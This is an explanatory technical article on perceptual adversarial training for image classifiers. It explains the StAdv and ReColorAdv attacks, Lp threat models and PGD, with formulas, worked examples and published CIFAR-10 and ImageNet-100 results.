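# Perceptual adversarial training and the non-Lp attacks used to test it: StAdv, ReColorAdv, JPEG, PPGD and LPA

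## Adversarial examples, threat models and adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains image classifiers to stay accurate on pictures that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) introduced PAT in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Earlier methods train the classifier on alterations that are small when measured pixel by pixel, while PAT uses alterations that are small under a learned measure of how similar two pictures look. The aim is to make the classifier also withstand kinds of alteration that were not used in training.

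*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example for an image $x$ and a classifier $C$ as a second image $x'$ that is visually similar to $x$ but that $C$ labels differently. Anyone can check the labels by running the classifier, but visual similarity has no exact definition, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

The alteration can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They used a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption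 as cautious but realistic, because a black-box attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting images against the real target.

### Threat models and Lp balls

A threat model is the set of changed versions of an image that an attacker is allowed to use. Without one, the question of whether a classifier is robust has no answer, since an attacker with no limits could simply swap in a picture of something else. Most research has drawn the limit with an Lp norm. If $\delta$ is the list of differences between the new pixel values and the old ones, then

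$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 2$, the Lp distance between two images is the straight-line distance. As $p$ goes to infinity, it becomes the largest single difference between their pixel values, written L∞. The Lp ball around an image contains every image within a fixed distance ε of it.

CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consists of colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image is 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ bound of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number at the same time, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. An L2 bound of 1 limits the combined change, so the attacker can move one number from 0 to 1 or move all 3,072 by about 0.018, which is under five levels. The values 8/255 and 1 can't be compared directly because each attack's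 bound has its own unit.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The standard defence is adversarial training: attack the classifier while it is still learning, and teach it the right label for the images that result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

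Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $(x, y)$ is an image and its true label drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the threat model permits, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximization to find the permitted change that increases the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization to find weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

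Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one short round:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

In their CIFAR-10 settings, ε is 8 and the step size α is 2, both measured in brightness levels from 0 to 255, and the attack runs for seven rounds from a random point inside the ball. For example, a red value of 100 in the original image can range from 92 to 108, and the random start might put it at 107.

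1. *Gradient.* One pass forward and one pass backward through the network show, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether the loss would rise or fall if that number went up slightly. For this red value, say, the loss would rise.
2. *Step.* PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves the value by the full step, from 107 to 109. Under L∞ the numbers do not share a budget, so there is no reason to move any of them by less.
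3. *Projection.* The value 109 lies outside the permitted range, so PGD puts it back at the nearest permitted value, 108.

All the other numbers go through the same round at the same time, and the next round starts from a fresh gradient at the new image. For an L2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself, so sensitive pixels change more than insensitive ones, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε. The step and the projection are easy for L2 and L∞ but much harder when a neural network defines the distance, as it does in the attacks built for PAT.

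After the last round, the network trains as usual on the altered images, and the attack on the next batch uses the updated weights. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure because, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for improving the outer problem. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate those conditions and that PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so they rely on experiments for support. The training loss fell steadily, and when they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Training on a weaker attack, a single large gradient step, taught the network to handle that narrow family of images but gave it no robustness to PGD.

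Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 scored 95.2% on these images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack.

### The margin loss, and how far to trust a robust accuracy

Any attack of this sort needs a loss to push upward, and the attacks built for PAT use one that compares logits. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, its logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit becomes the answer. Writing $z_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ and $y$ for the true class, Laidlaw and colleagues define the margin loss as

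$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) = \max_{i \neq y}\big(z_i(x) - z_y(x)\big),$$

the largest wrong logit minus the true one. If a picture of a cat gets 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin loss is −1.8. Once an attacker has pushed that figure above zero, the classifier gives a wrong answer.

The idea comes from Carlini and Wagner, whose version is for attacks that target one particular wrong class. A parameter, κ, sets how far that class must lead before the attack stops. With κ at zero, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attack can end at an image that barely crosses the decision boundary, and a further slight change may undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of loss can greatly affect an attack's success, but it made little difference on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry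 and colleagues. The network's accuracy was 46.8% against 30 steps with a Carlini–Wagner loss and 45.8% against 20 ordinary PGD steps.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack. The measured figure is an upper bound, because another permitted change might still succeed on an image where the attack failed. For example, defensive distillation, a defence from before adversarial training became standard, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks succeeded against it every time.

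For L2 and L∞ balls, the usual safeguard is now AutoAttack, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made the standard test in *RobustBench*, their public ranking of defences. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images on which the earlier ones failed: two PGD variants that set their own step sizes, one attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one black-box attack.

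### Why an Lp ball is a poor stand-in for "looks the same"

An Lp norm compares two images pixel by pixel, regardless of what they depict. If a CIFAR-sized picture with a black left half and a white right half is shifted one pixel to the right, a person would hardly notice. But one column of 32 pixels changes from white to black in all three colours, so 96 numbers change by the full amount of 1. The L2 distance is √96, about 9.8, nearly ten times the bound of 1 that Laidlaw and colleagues allow on CIFAR-10. The L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. Distances can also be large for real photographs, which have softer edges but many more of them. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images from Engstrom and colleagues' work and found L2 distances of at least 15.83,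 out of a maximum possible 55.43.

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether images that are close in Lp distance can look different to people. They showed pictures to 399 people online and asked what was in them. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, participants chose the right class 91% of the time in one study and 93% in another. On images altered to mislead people as well as networks, accuracy fell to 36% at an L∞ distance of 0.1 and to 57% at an L2 distance of 6. These distances are more than three times the common L∞ bound of 8/255 and six times the common L2 bound of 1, and Sharif and colleagues concede that tighter bounds might make it impossible to fool people. At the common bounds, the better-supported criticism is therefore that the Lp ball leaves out many changes that people would barely notice.

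Classifiers are weak against those omitted changes. Engstrom and colleagues searched over rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to three pixels, and cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93% to 3%. A 30° rotation is visible, so the attack doesn't test imperceptible changes, but the object remains as recognisable as before. They also found that robustness to pixel-wise changes did not carry over to rotations and shifts.

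The result that best motivates PAT comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of up to 8/255. It kept 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at that bound, but only 4.8% under StAdv, an attack that slightly shifts the positions of pixels. An ordinary network with no adversarial training scored 0.0% on both, so the training protected substantially against L∞ changes and very little against displaced pixels. How much protection carries over depends on the unseen attack. The same L∞-trained network kept 19.2% accuracy under L2 changes and 54.5% under an attack that shifts colours, compared with 0.0% and 0.4% for the ordinary network. A network trained against StAdv instead kept 53.9% under StAdv and 0.1% under L∞ changes.

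One response is to replace the norm with a measure closer to human vision, but the obvious candidates also have problems. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment on which image differences people can just notice. None of the measures it tried matched people's judgements well, including SSIM, an established index of image quality, and norms computed on a neural network's internal representation. The closest was a pixel norm with $p = 3$. This is a reason for caution about PAT, whose similarity measure also comes from a network's internal representation. Researchers still study Lp norms, as in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), and these norms are at least simple to compute and to project onto.

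### Narrow, perceptual and unrestricted threat models

Laidlaw and colleagues call a threat model narrow when it permits only one specified type of change, such as a perturbation within an L2 or L∞ ball, small displacements of pixels, or shifts of colour. A defender can train against several narrow threat models at once, but this usually weakens the protection against each of them and does not protect against types of change that nobody has thought of.

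The perceptual threat model permits every change that a person cannot see, whatever its type. It is defined using a hypothetical true perceptual distance $d^*(x, x')$, equal to how different two images appear to humans, and a threshold $\epsilon^*$ below which people cannot tell them apart. The model contains every $x'$ with $d^*(x, x') \le \epsilon^*$, and the threshold may vary from image to image. Narrow threat models with modest bounds fall almost entirely inside it.

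The unrestricted threat model is even wider. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with a proposal for a public contest. Defenders would submit a classifier that labels pictures "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers, with full access to the classifier, could submit any picture, and would win if the classifier confidently gave one label where every human judge gave the other. The contest needed human judges because the picture did not have to resemble a labelled original, so only people could determine its true class.

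Adversarial patches fit the unrestricted threat model but not the perceptual one. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a printable sticker so salient to a network that it determines the predicted label whatever else is in view. When the sticker was placed on a table, the classifier labelled a photograph of the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The altered scene falls outside the perceptual model because anyone can see the sticker. The attack still counts as unrestricted because the sticker does not change what the other objects on the table are, and a person would still name them correctly.

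PAT targets only the perceptual threat model, so a classifier could be perfectly robust under that model and still be fooled by a visible change such as a sticker. Training against the perceptual threat model directly is impractical because measuring the true perceptual distance $d^*$ requires human judgments, and training would need them for millions of images. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replace $d^*$ with LPIPS, a computable distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a neural network. They call the set of images within a given LPIPS distance of the original the neural perceptual threat model (NPTM).

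## StAdv: attacks that move pixels

StAdv shifts parts of an image and leaves their colours almost unchanged. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) as an alternative to attacks that edit pixel values directly. Their version discourages uneven movement but doesn't limit how far pixels can move. Laidlaw and colleagues test PAT with a later version that sets a limit.

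### Flow fields and bilinear sampling

The attacker chooses a flow field, which assigns a displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$ to every pixel of the new image. The displacement gives the place in the original image from which that pixel takes its colour. For pixel $i$, the sampling point is

$$(u^{(i)}, v^{(i)}) = \big(u^{(i)}_{\text{adv}} + \Delta u^{(i)},\; v^{(i)}_{\text{adv}} + \Delta v^{(i)}\big),$$

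where $(u^{(i)}_{\text{adv}}, v^{(i)}_{\text{adv}})$ is the pixel's own position. Because the displacements run backwards, from the new image to the old one, every new pixel receives exactly one colour. If the attacker pushed old pixels forwards, some positions would receive two colours and others none. The three colour values of a pixel share one displacement, so a flow field for a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 numbers, against the 3,072 that an Lp attacker controls.

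The sampling point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then mixes the four pixels around it:

$$x^{(i)}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(u^{(i)}, v^{(i)})} x^{(q)}\,\big(1-|u^{(i)}-u^{(q)}|\big)\big(1-|v^{(i)}-v^{(q)}|\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of those four pixels and $x^{(q)}$ is the original value at pixel $q$. Closer pixels get larger weights, and the four weights add up to 1.

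Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and its right-hand neighbour has the value 200. If the flow moves the sampling point 0.3 pixel to the right, the new value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. This change of 30 levels is almost four times what an L∞ bound of 8/255 allows. If the neighbour had also been 100, the value would not have changed. StAdv therefore has no effect in flat areas, and along a straight edge only movement across the edge matters. Each new value is a weighted average of four pixels, so it can't be brighter than the brightest of them or darker than the darkest. This means StAdv can't add noise to a clear sky as an L∞ attack can.

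To find a harmful flow, the attacker needs to know how the classifier's loss responds to each displacement. As the sampling point moves between two pixels, the new value changes linearly, with a slope equal to the difference between their values. In the example, the slope is 100 levels per pixel. If backpropagation shows that the loss rises by 0.002 per level at this pixel, the loss rises by 0.2 per pixel of displacement. The open-source stadv package implements the formula as a network layer, so the gradient passes through it as through any other layer. The slope can jump when the sampling point crosses from one pair of pixels to the next, but this causes little trouble in practice. Rounding to the nearest pixel would be much worse because tiny movements would usually change nothing, leaving the attacker no gradient to follow.

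### The 2018 objective

Xiao and colleagues look for the flow field $f$ that minimises a sum of two losses:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(f).$$

The first is a margin loss in the style of Carlini and Wagner, aimed at a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x,f) = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} g(x_{\text{adv}})_i - g(x_{\text{adv}})_t,\; \kappa\Big),$$

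where $g(\cdot)_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and κ is zero in their experiments. The second loss measures how unevenly the picture moves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(f) = \sum_{p}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{\big(\Delta u^{(p)}-\Delta u^{(q)}\big)^2 + \big(\Delta v^{(p)}-\Delta v^{(q)}\big)^2}.$$

This time $\mathcal{N}(p)$ contains the pixels adjacent to $p$. The main experiments set τ to 0.05.

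The flow loss is smaller when neighbouring pixels move together. With four neighbours per pixel, moving a single pixel by 0.3 while its neighbours stay still adds 2.4 to the flow loss, or 0.12 after multiplication by τ. Moving 100 scattered pixels this way adds 12 to the weighted loss. If the 100 pixels form a 10 × 10 block and move together, only the pairs across the block's border have different displacements, and the weighted loss rises by just 1.2.

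The flow loss depends only on the differences between neighbouring displacements, so if every pixel moves five places to the left, the loss is zero. The 2018 attack therefore has no equivalent of ε. It searches for a smooth flow that fools the network, and the size of the movement depends on the image, the network and τ.

Xiao and colleagues solve the problem with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent.

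### The original experiments

The attack almost always succeeded against ordinary networks. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues attacked three small networks that classified at least 98.5% of unaltered digits correctly, and the attack succeeded 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 99.56% of the time against a ResNet-32 with 0.47 million parameters, and almost as often, 98.84% of the time, against a wide ResNet-34 with 46 million, about a hundred times as many.

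The flows gathered at the edges of objects, as expected from the interpolation formula. Separate attacks made the classifier label a photograph of a mountain bike as "goldfish", "Maltese dog" and "tabby cat". Nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, although the picture contained other objects. In further experiments, Xiao and colleagues searched for the τ that gave the least deformation, and the typical displacement was still about 19 times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

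They also altered 600 photographs from a set compatible with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and asked 93 people to judge them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each trial showed an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then gave the participant unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each person could do at most 50 trials. Across 2,740 answers, participants chose the altered image 47.01% of the time, with a margin of ±1.96 points. If they could not tell the two apart, the expected figure would be 50%.

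For that many answers, the margin is about the size of a 95% confidence interval, so participants probably did favour the originals slightly. The question was also lenient, because a slightly bent bicycle can look realistic while differing visibly from the original, and participants were not asked whether the two pictures were the same. Laidlaw and colleagues did ask that about the bounded version, and at their middle bound people called 17% of the pairs different.

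Xiao and colleagues then tried the attack on defended networks. Against a wide ResNet-34 trained with PGD adversarial training, StAdv succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 14.9% for a single-step gradient attack and 13.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. StAdv images are therefore harder for such a network, but all three rates are probably too low for direct attacks. The similar network of Mądry and colleagues got more than half of the images wrong under direct PGD, so the 13.9% rate suggests that Xiao and colleagues made their images against an undefended network and then tested them on the defended one. StAdv was much more effective in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), the paper that introduced the colour attack ReColorAdv, where it reduced an L∞-trained ResNet-32 from 84.8% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 16.0%.

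Blurring might undo a finely tuned change, so Xiao and colleagues also tested it as a defence. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours restored the correct class for only 45% to 50% of the StAdv images on CIFAR-10, whereas Carlini and Wagner had found that the same blur restored it for about 80% of the images from their own attack. When Xiao and colleagues attacked the network with the blur included, StAdv again succeeded nearly every time.

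### The bounded version used to test PAT

StAdv needs a limit to serve as a test. Laidlaw and Feizi describe it as moving each pixel by "a small, bounded distance" along a smooth flow field, and Laidlaw and colleagues set a numerical bound in the PAT experiments. A maximum displacement is easy to enforce because the attacker can clip each pixel's displacement separately, much as PGD clips pixel values under L∞. It also prevents the attacker from shifting the whole image without limit.

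Laidlaw and Feizi also changed the optimiser, replacing L-BFGS with projected gradient descent whose steps come from Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter. They ran 100 iterations during training and 300 during testing, and kept the result from the iteration with the lowest loss. Laidlaw and colleagues used 10 iterations in training and 200 in testing.

When Laidlaw and Feizi raised the number of StAdv iterations from 100 to 300, accuracy fell from 17.8% to 16.0% for the L∞-trained network and from 30.5% to 26.2% for a network trained on StAdv itself. AutoAttack does not cover StAdv, so researchers usually measure robust accuracy under StAdv with a single optimiser.

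On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, Laidlaw and colleagues tested StAdv at bounds of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. Against a network trained on StAdv, the attack's success rates were 28.1%, 34.7% and 55.4%. These rates include images the network misclassifies without any attack, which made up 22.9% of the test set in their main comparison at the middle bound.

Their paper does not give the unit of these bounds, but it is unlikely to be the pixel. Moving a sampling point sideways by 0.05 pixel changes a value by more than 4 levels only if the neighbouring value is more than 80 levels away, so most pixels would change by at most 4/255. Yet on ImageNet-100, an L∞-trained network kept 55.7% accuracy under L∞ changes of 4/255 and only 4.6% under StAdv at 0.05.

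The bound of 0.05 is more plausibly a fraction of the image's size. Laidlaw and colleagues built their attacks in PyTorch, a library whose standard resampling routine measures positions from −1 at one edge of an image to 1 at the other. On that scale, 0.05 is a fortieth of the width, or 5.6 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide image and 0.8 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. If this reading is right, the same bound lets pixels move seven times as far in the larger images.

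For CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues say only that they used the "original bounds" for StAdv. The 2018 attack had no bound, so they presumably mean the bounds from Laidlaw and Feizi's earlier experiments, but that paper doesn't give a number for StAdv either. Other researchers can run the same attack with the public package *perceptual-advex*. A different implementation may allow a different amount of movement at the same ε, so StAdv accuracies from the two may not be comparable.

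### Elastic, rotation and translation

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) adapts StAdv into an attack called Elastic, which guarantees smoothness without a penalty. The attacker chooses a rough field $W$ of displacements, none larger than ε horizontally or vertically. A Gaussian kernel smooths $W$ into a field $V$ by replacing each displacement with a weighted average of those around it. The attack then moves the pixels according to $V$, using the same bilinear sampling as StAdv. To improve $W$, the attacker backpropagates the gradient through the smoothing.

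For images of 224 × 224 pixels, the kernel covers 25 × 25 pixels and has a standard deviation of about 3. Averaging can't make a displacement larger, so the bound on $W$ also holds for $V$. Averaging also limits how sharply the picture can bend. Even if $W$ jumps from −ε to ε between two adjacent columns of pixels, the smoothed displacements on either side of the jump differ by only about a quarter of ε. StAdv penalizes such a bend, whereas Elastic can't produce a sharper one.

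Elastic's ε is in pixels because $V$ is added directly to pixel coordinates. Kang and colleagues used values from 0.25 to 16 on ImageNet-100. At the smallest value, the best accuracy they could get by training against Elastic was 85.9%, close to the 86.7% an ordinary network scored on unaltered images. At the largest, it was 22.5%. They found Elastic harder to optimise than their other attacks and gave it 30 steps during training instead of 10. Laidlaw and colleagues used only 10 iterations when training their StAdv networks, so adversarial training against StAdv may be able to produce stronger networks than theirs.

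Rotation and translation are also flow fields, but one angle and two shifts determine every displacement. With so few numbers to choose, Engstrom and colleagues could try many combinations. StAdv adjusts thousands of numbers and can bend one part of an object without moving the rest.

The 2018 flow loss penalizes rotation but not translation. Shifting a CIFAR-10 image by three pixels adds nothing to the loss. Rotating it by 30° makes every pair of adjacent displacements differ by about 0.52 pixel, which adds up to a penalty of roughly 100 at τ = 0.05, far more than an attacker would normally gain from the margin loss. The rotation also moves the corners of the image by more than 11 pixels, but a bound of 0.05 would probably allow only 0.8 pixel. StAdv therefore tests small local bending, and high accuracy under it is not evidence that a classifier can handle rotated images.

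## ReColorAdv: attacks that change colours

ReColorAdv leaves every pixel in its place and changes the colours by one rule for the whole picture. Laidlaw and Feizi introduced it as their main example of a functional threat model, in which the attacker chooses a single function $f$ and applies it to every pixel:

$$(x_1,\ldots,x_n) \;\to\; (f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_n)).$$

Here $x_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$, given as three numbers. An Lp attack is additive, meaning it adds a separate change $\delta_i$ to each pixel. It can therefore turn two pixels of the same colour into different colours, whereas a functional attack always maps them to the same colour.

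### Large changes that keep the picture intact

If a patch of uniform blue sky becomes uniformly and slightly greener, the picture keeps its edges and shading. Changing each pixel by the same amount in a random direction would look like noise. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore let ReColorAdv change colours by more than an L∞ attack is normally allowed to.

Suppose an attacker brightens a 224 × 224 colour photograph by adding 0.06 to all 150,528 of its values, none of which was above 0.94. Each value rises by about 15 levels on the 0–255 scale, and the L2 distance from the original is 0.06 × √150,528, or about 23.3. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues test classifiers at an L2 bound of 1200 on the 0–255 scale, which is about 4.7 on the 0–1 scale. The brightened photograph is about five times that far from the original, and it also exceeds their L∞ bound of 4 levels. To fit within the L2 bound,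 the brightening would have to shrink to about three levels.

In return, the attacker gives up a lot of freedom. For example, an image might have 500 sky pixels of the same blue, where brightening would raise the classifier's loss at 300 and lower it at the other 200. An additive attack can brighten the 300 and darken the 200, but a functional attack has to change all 500 in the same way, so much of the effect cancels out.

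Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining additive and functional changes can produce images that neither can produce alone. Take a grey image with two pixels of value 0.8, an additive limit of 0.03, and a functional attack that can scale brightness by up to 10%. Darkening by 10% gives 0.72 for both pixels, and adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.75 and 0.72. The additive attack alone can't produce this image because the second pixel has changed by 0.08. The functional attack alone can't either, because it gives equal pixels equal values. The proof requires the functional limit to be larger than the additive one, and at least one pixel to be brighter than the additive limit divided by the functional one, which is 0.3 here.

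### The grid of control colours

ReColorAdv places a grid of points in the three-dimensional space of colours. The attacker chooses new values only for the grid colours $g_j$, and $f$ maps the other colours by trilinear interpolation, the three-dimensional version of the mixing that StAdv uses between pixels. Every colour lies in a small box with eight grid points at its corners, and its change is a weighted average of the changes at those corners, with more weight on the closer ones. For example, suppose a colour matches the grid exactly in green and blue and lies a quarter of the way between two grid points in red. If the nearer point moves by 0.06 in red and the farther one by 0.02, the colour moves by 0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.05 in red.

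Two restrictions keep $f$ from changing the picture too much. The first is a limit $\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3$ on how far a colour can move along each dimension of the colour space. The attacker enforces it by clipping the changes at the grid points, and it then holds for all colours in between, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The second restriction requires similar colours to change in similar ways, so that if green gets lighter, yellowish green does too. Laidlaw and Feizi first define it as a hard limit but find that difficult to enforce, so they use a penalty:

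$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(f) = \sum_{g_j}\sum_{g_k \in \mathcal{N}(g_j)} \big\|(f(g_j)-g_j)-(f(g_k)-g_k)\big\|_2,$$

where $\mathcal{N}(g_j)$ contains the neighbours of $g_j$ in the grid. The formula has the same form as StAdv's flow loss, with neighbouring colours in place of neighbouring pixels.

The attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$ with λ = 0.05, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the margin loss with its sign reversed, cut off at zero once the classifier is wrong. (The paper prints the loss without reversing the sign, but minimising that version would help the classifier.) As with StAdv, the smoothness term penalises isolated changes but not moving all colours together, though the limit on each dimension still applies.

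Laidlaw and Feizi optimise $f$ as they did StAdv, by projected gradient descent with Adam. The gradient at a grid point sums the effects of all pixels with nearby colours. With their learning rate of 0.001, Adam usually moves a parameter by at most about 0.001 per round, so a grid point needs around 60 rounds to reach a limit of 0.06.

The grid in Laidlaw and Feizi's main version has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels. If those pixels had widely different colours, $f$ could change almost every one separately, and only the smoothness penalty would restrict it. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so many of them must share a box of the grid. The rule that equal colours stay equal therefore probably restricts the attacker more in large images than in small ones.

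### Why CIELUV instead of RGB

Classifiers normally take red, green and blue (RGB) values, but the distance between two colours in RGB is a poor measure of how different they look. RGB also mixes brightness and colour, since raising any of the three values changes both. The CIELUV colour space has one coordinate, L, for brightness and two, U and V, for colour. The straight-line distance between two colours in CIELUV roughly matches how different they look. ReColorAdv can convert the image to CIELUV, apply $f$ there, and convert the result back.

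In Laidlaw and Feizi's example, the RGB version leaves bright green patches, while the CIELUV version looks more realistic. But when the grid was too fine in the brightness direction (L), the CIELUV attack sometimes turned the light parts of an object one colour and the dark parts another, so that a white car might become green in the light and purple in the shade. Using only 16 grid points for L, against 32 each for U and V, makes light and dark versions of a colour change in more similar ways.

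ReColorAdv is stronger in some other colour spaces than in CIELUV. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 92.3% accuracy on unaltered images, the attack reduced accuracy to 8.2% in RGB, 4.4% in CIELUV, 2.6% in YPbPr (a video format) and 2.1% in an approximation of HSV (hue, saturation, value). Laidlaw and Feizi chose CIELUV because neither of the last two spaces reflects human vision accurately, and exact HSV is also hard to differentiate. They also tried separate RGB limits of 0.05 for green, to which the eye is most sensitive, 0.1 for red and 0.15 for blue. Accuracy was 8.4%, almost the same as with equal limits. In CIELUV, a simpler attack with an independent function for each coordinate reduced accuracy only to 8.4%, compared with 4.4% when the new value of each coordinate could depend on all three.

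The main experiments limit changes to 0.1 per channel in RGB, about 25 levels, and 0.06 per coordinate in CIELUV. In CIELUV, L runs from 0 to 100, so it can change by 6 units, but the limit for U and V is unclear. Laidlaw and Feizi's formula scales U and V from a range of 200 units, which makes the limit 12 units. Their text gives 3 units, on the grounds that people notice changes in colour more than changes in brightness. If the code follows the formula, the attack can change U and V four times as much as the text says.

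The claim about brightness is also open to question. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view that people notice distortions in brightness more than distortions in colour, which is also why image compression discards more colour detail. Their attack moves the colour channels of an image with a flow field and leaves the brightness channel alone. In a test with ten photographs, participants judged 77.5% of the attacked images to be the same as the original, against 50.5% for StAdv and 87.0% for identical pairs. Both views could be right, because their attack makes small local distortions while ReColorAdv shifts the colour of whole regions.

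Earlier colour attacks used much less flexible functions. Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 attack, for example, shifts every pixel's hue by one amount and its saturation by another. With only two numbers to choose, an attacker may need large values to fool the network, and Laidlaw and Feizi point to green skies and purple grass in the images such attacks produce. ReColorAdv's grid lets it make many small changes to different colours.

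### ReColorAdv alone and combined with other attacks

Laidlaw and Feizi measured accuracy only on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-32. For each attack, they trained an already trained network for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on batches that were half original images and half adversarial ones. They also combined attacks by applying them one after another to the same image and optimising all their parameters together. The L∞ bound was 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent and uses the CIELUV version of ReColorAdv.

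| Training | No attack | ReColor | L∞ | StAdv | ReColor + L∞ | ReColor + StAdv | StAdv + L∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReColor | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| StAdv | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
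| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 |

ReColorAdv nearly always fools an ordinary network, but training against L∞ changes protects well against it. An L∞-trained network kept 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv, compared with 45.8% for a network trained on ReColorAdv itself. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest this is probably because ReColorAdv and L∞ attacks both change pixel values in place, whereas StAdv moves content between pixels. The choice of colour space made a large difference, as the same L∞-trained network kept 74.9% accuracy under the RGB version of ReColorAdv.

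TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's output on an altered image and its output on the original. It used only L∞ changes in training, yet it gave the best accuracy under every attack in the table. Some of this advantage may be due to the network rather than the training method, because Laidlaw and Feizi's example images for TRADES come from a larger wide ResNet.

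Training on all three attacks combined worked poorly. The network had only 3.6% accuracy under the combined attack and did worse under each single attack than the L∞-trained network. The attack used in training was probably too weak, because it ran for 100 rounds while the test attack ran for 300. When Laidlaw and Feizi tested the network with 100 rounds, its accuracy was 8.8%. They suggest that combined attacks need more rounds, and so more computation during training, because they have more parameters to optimise.

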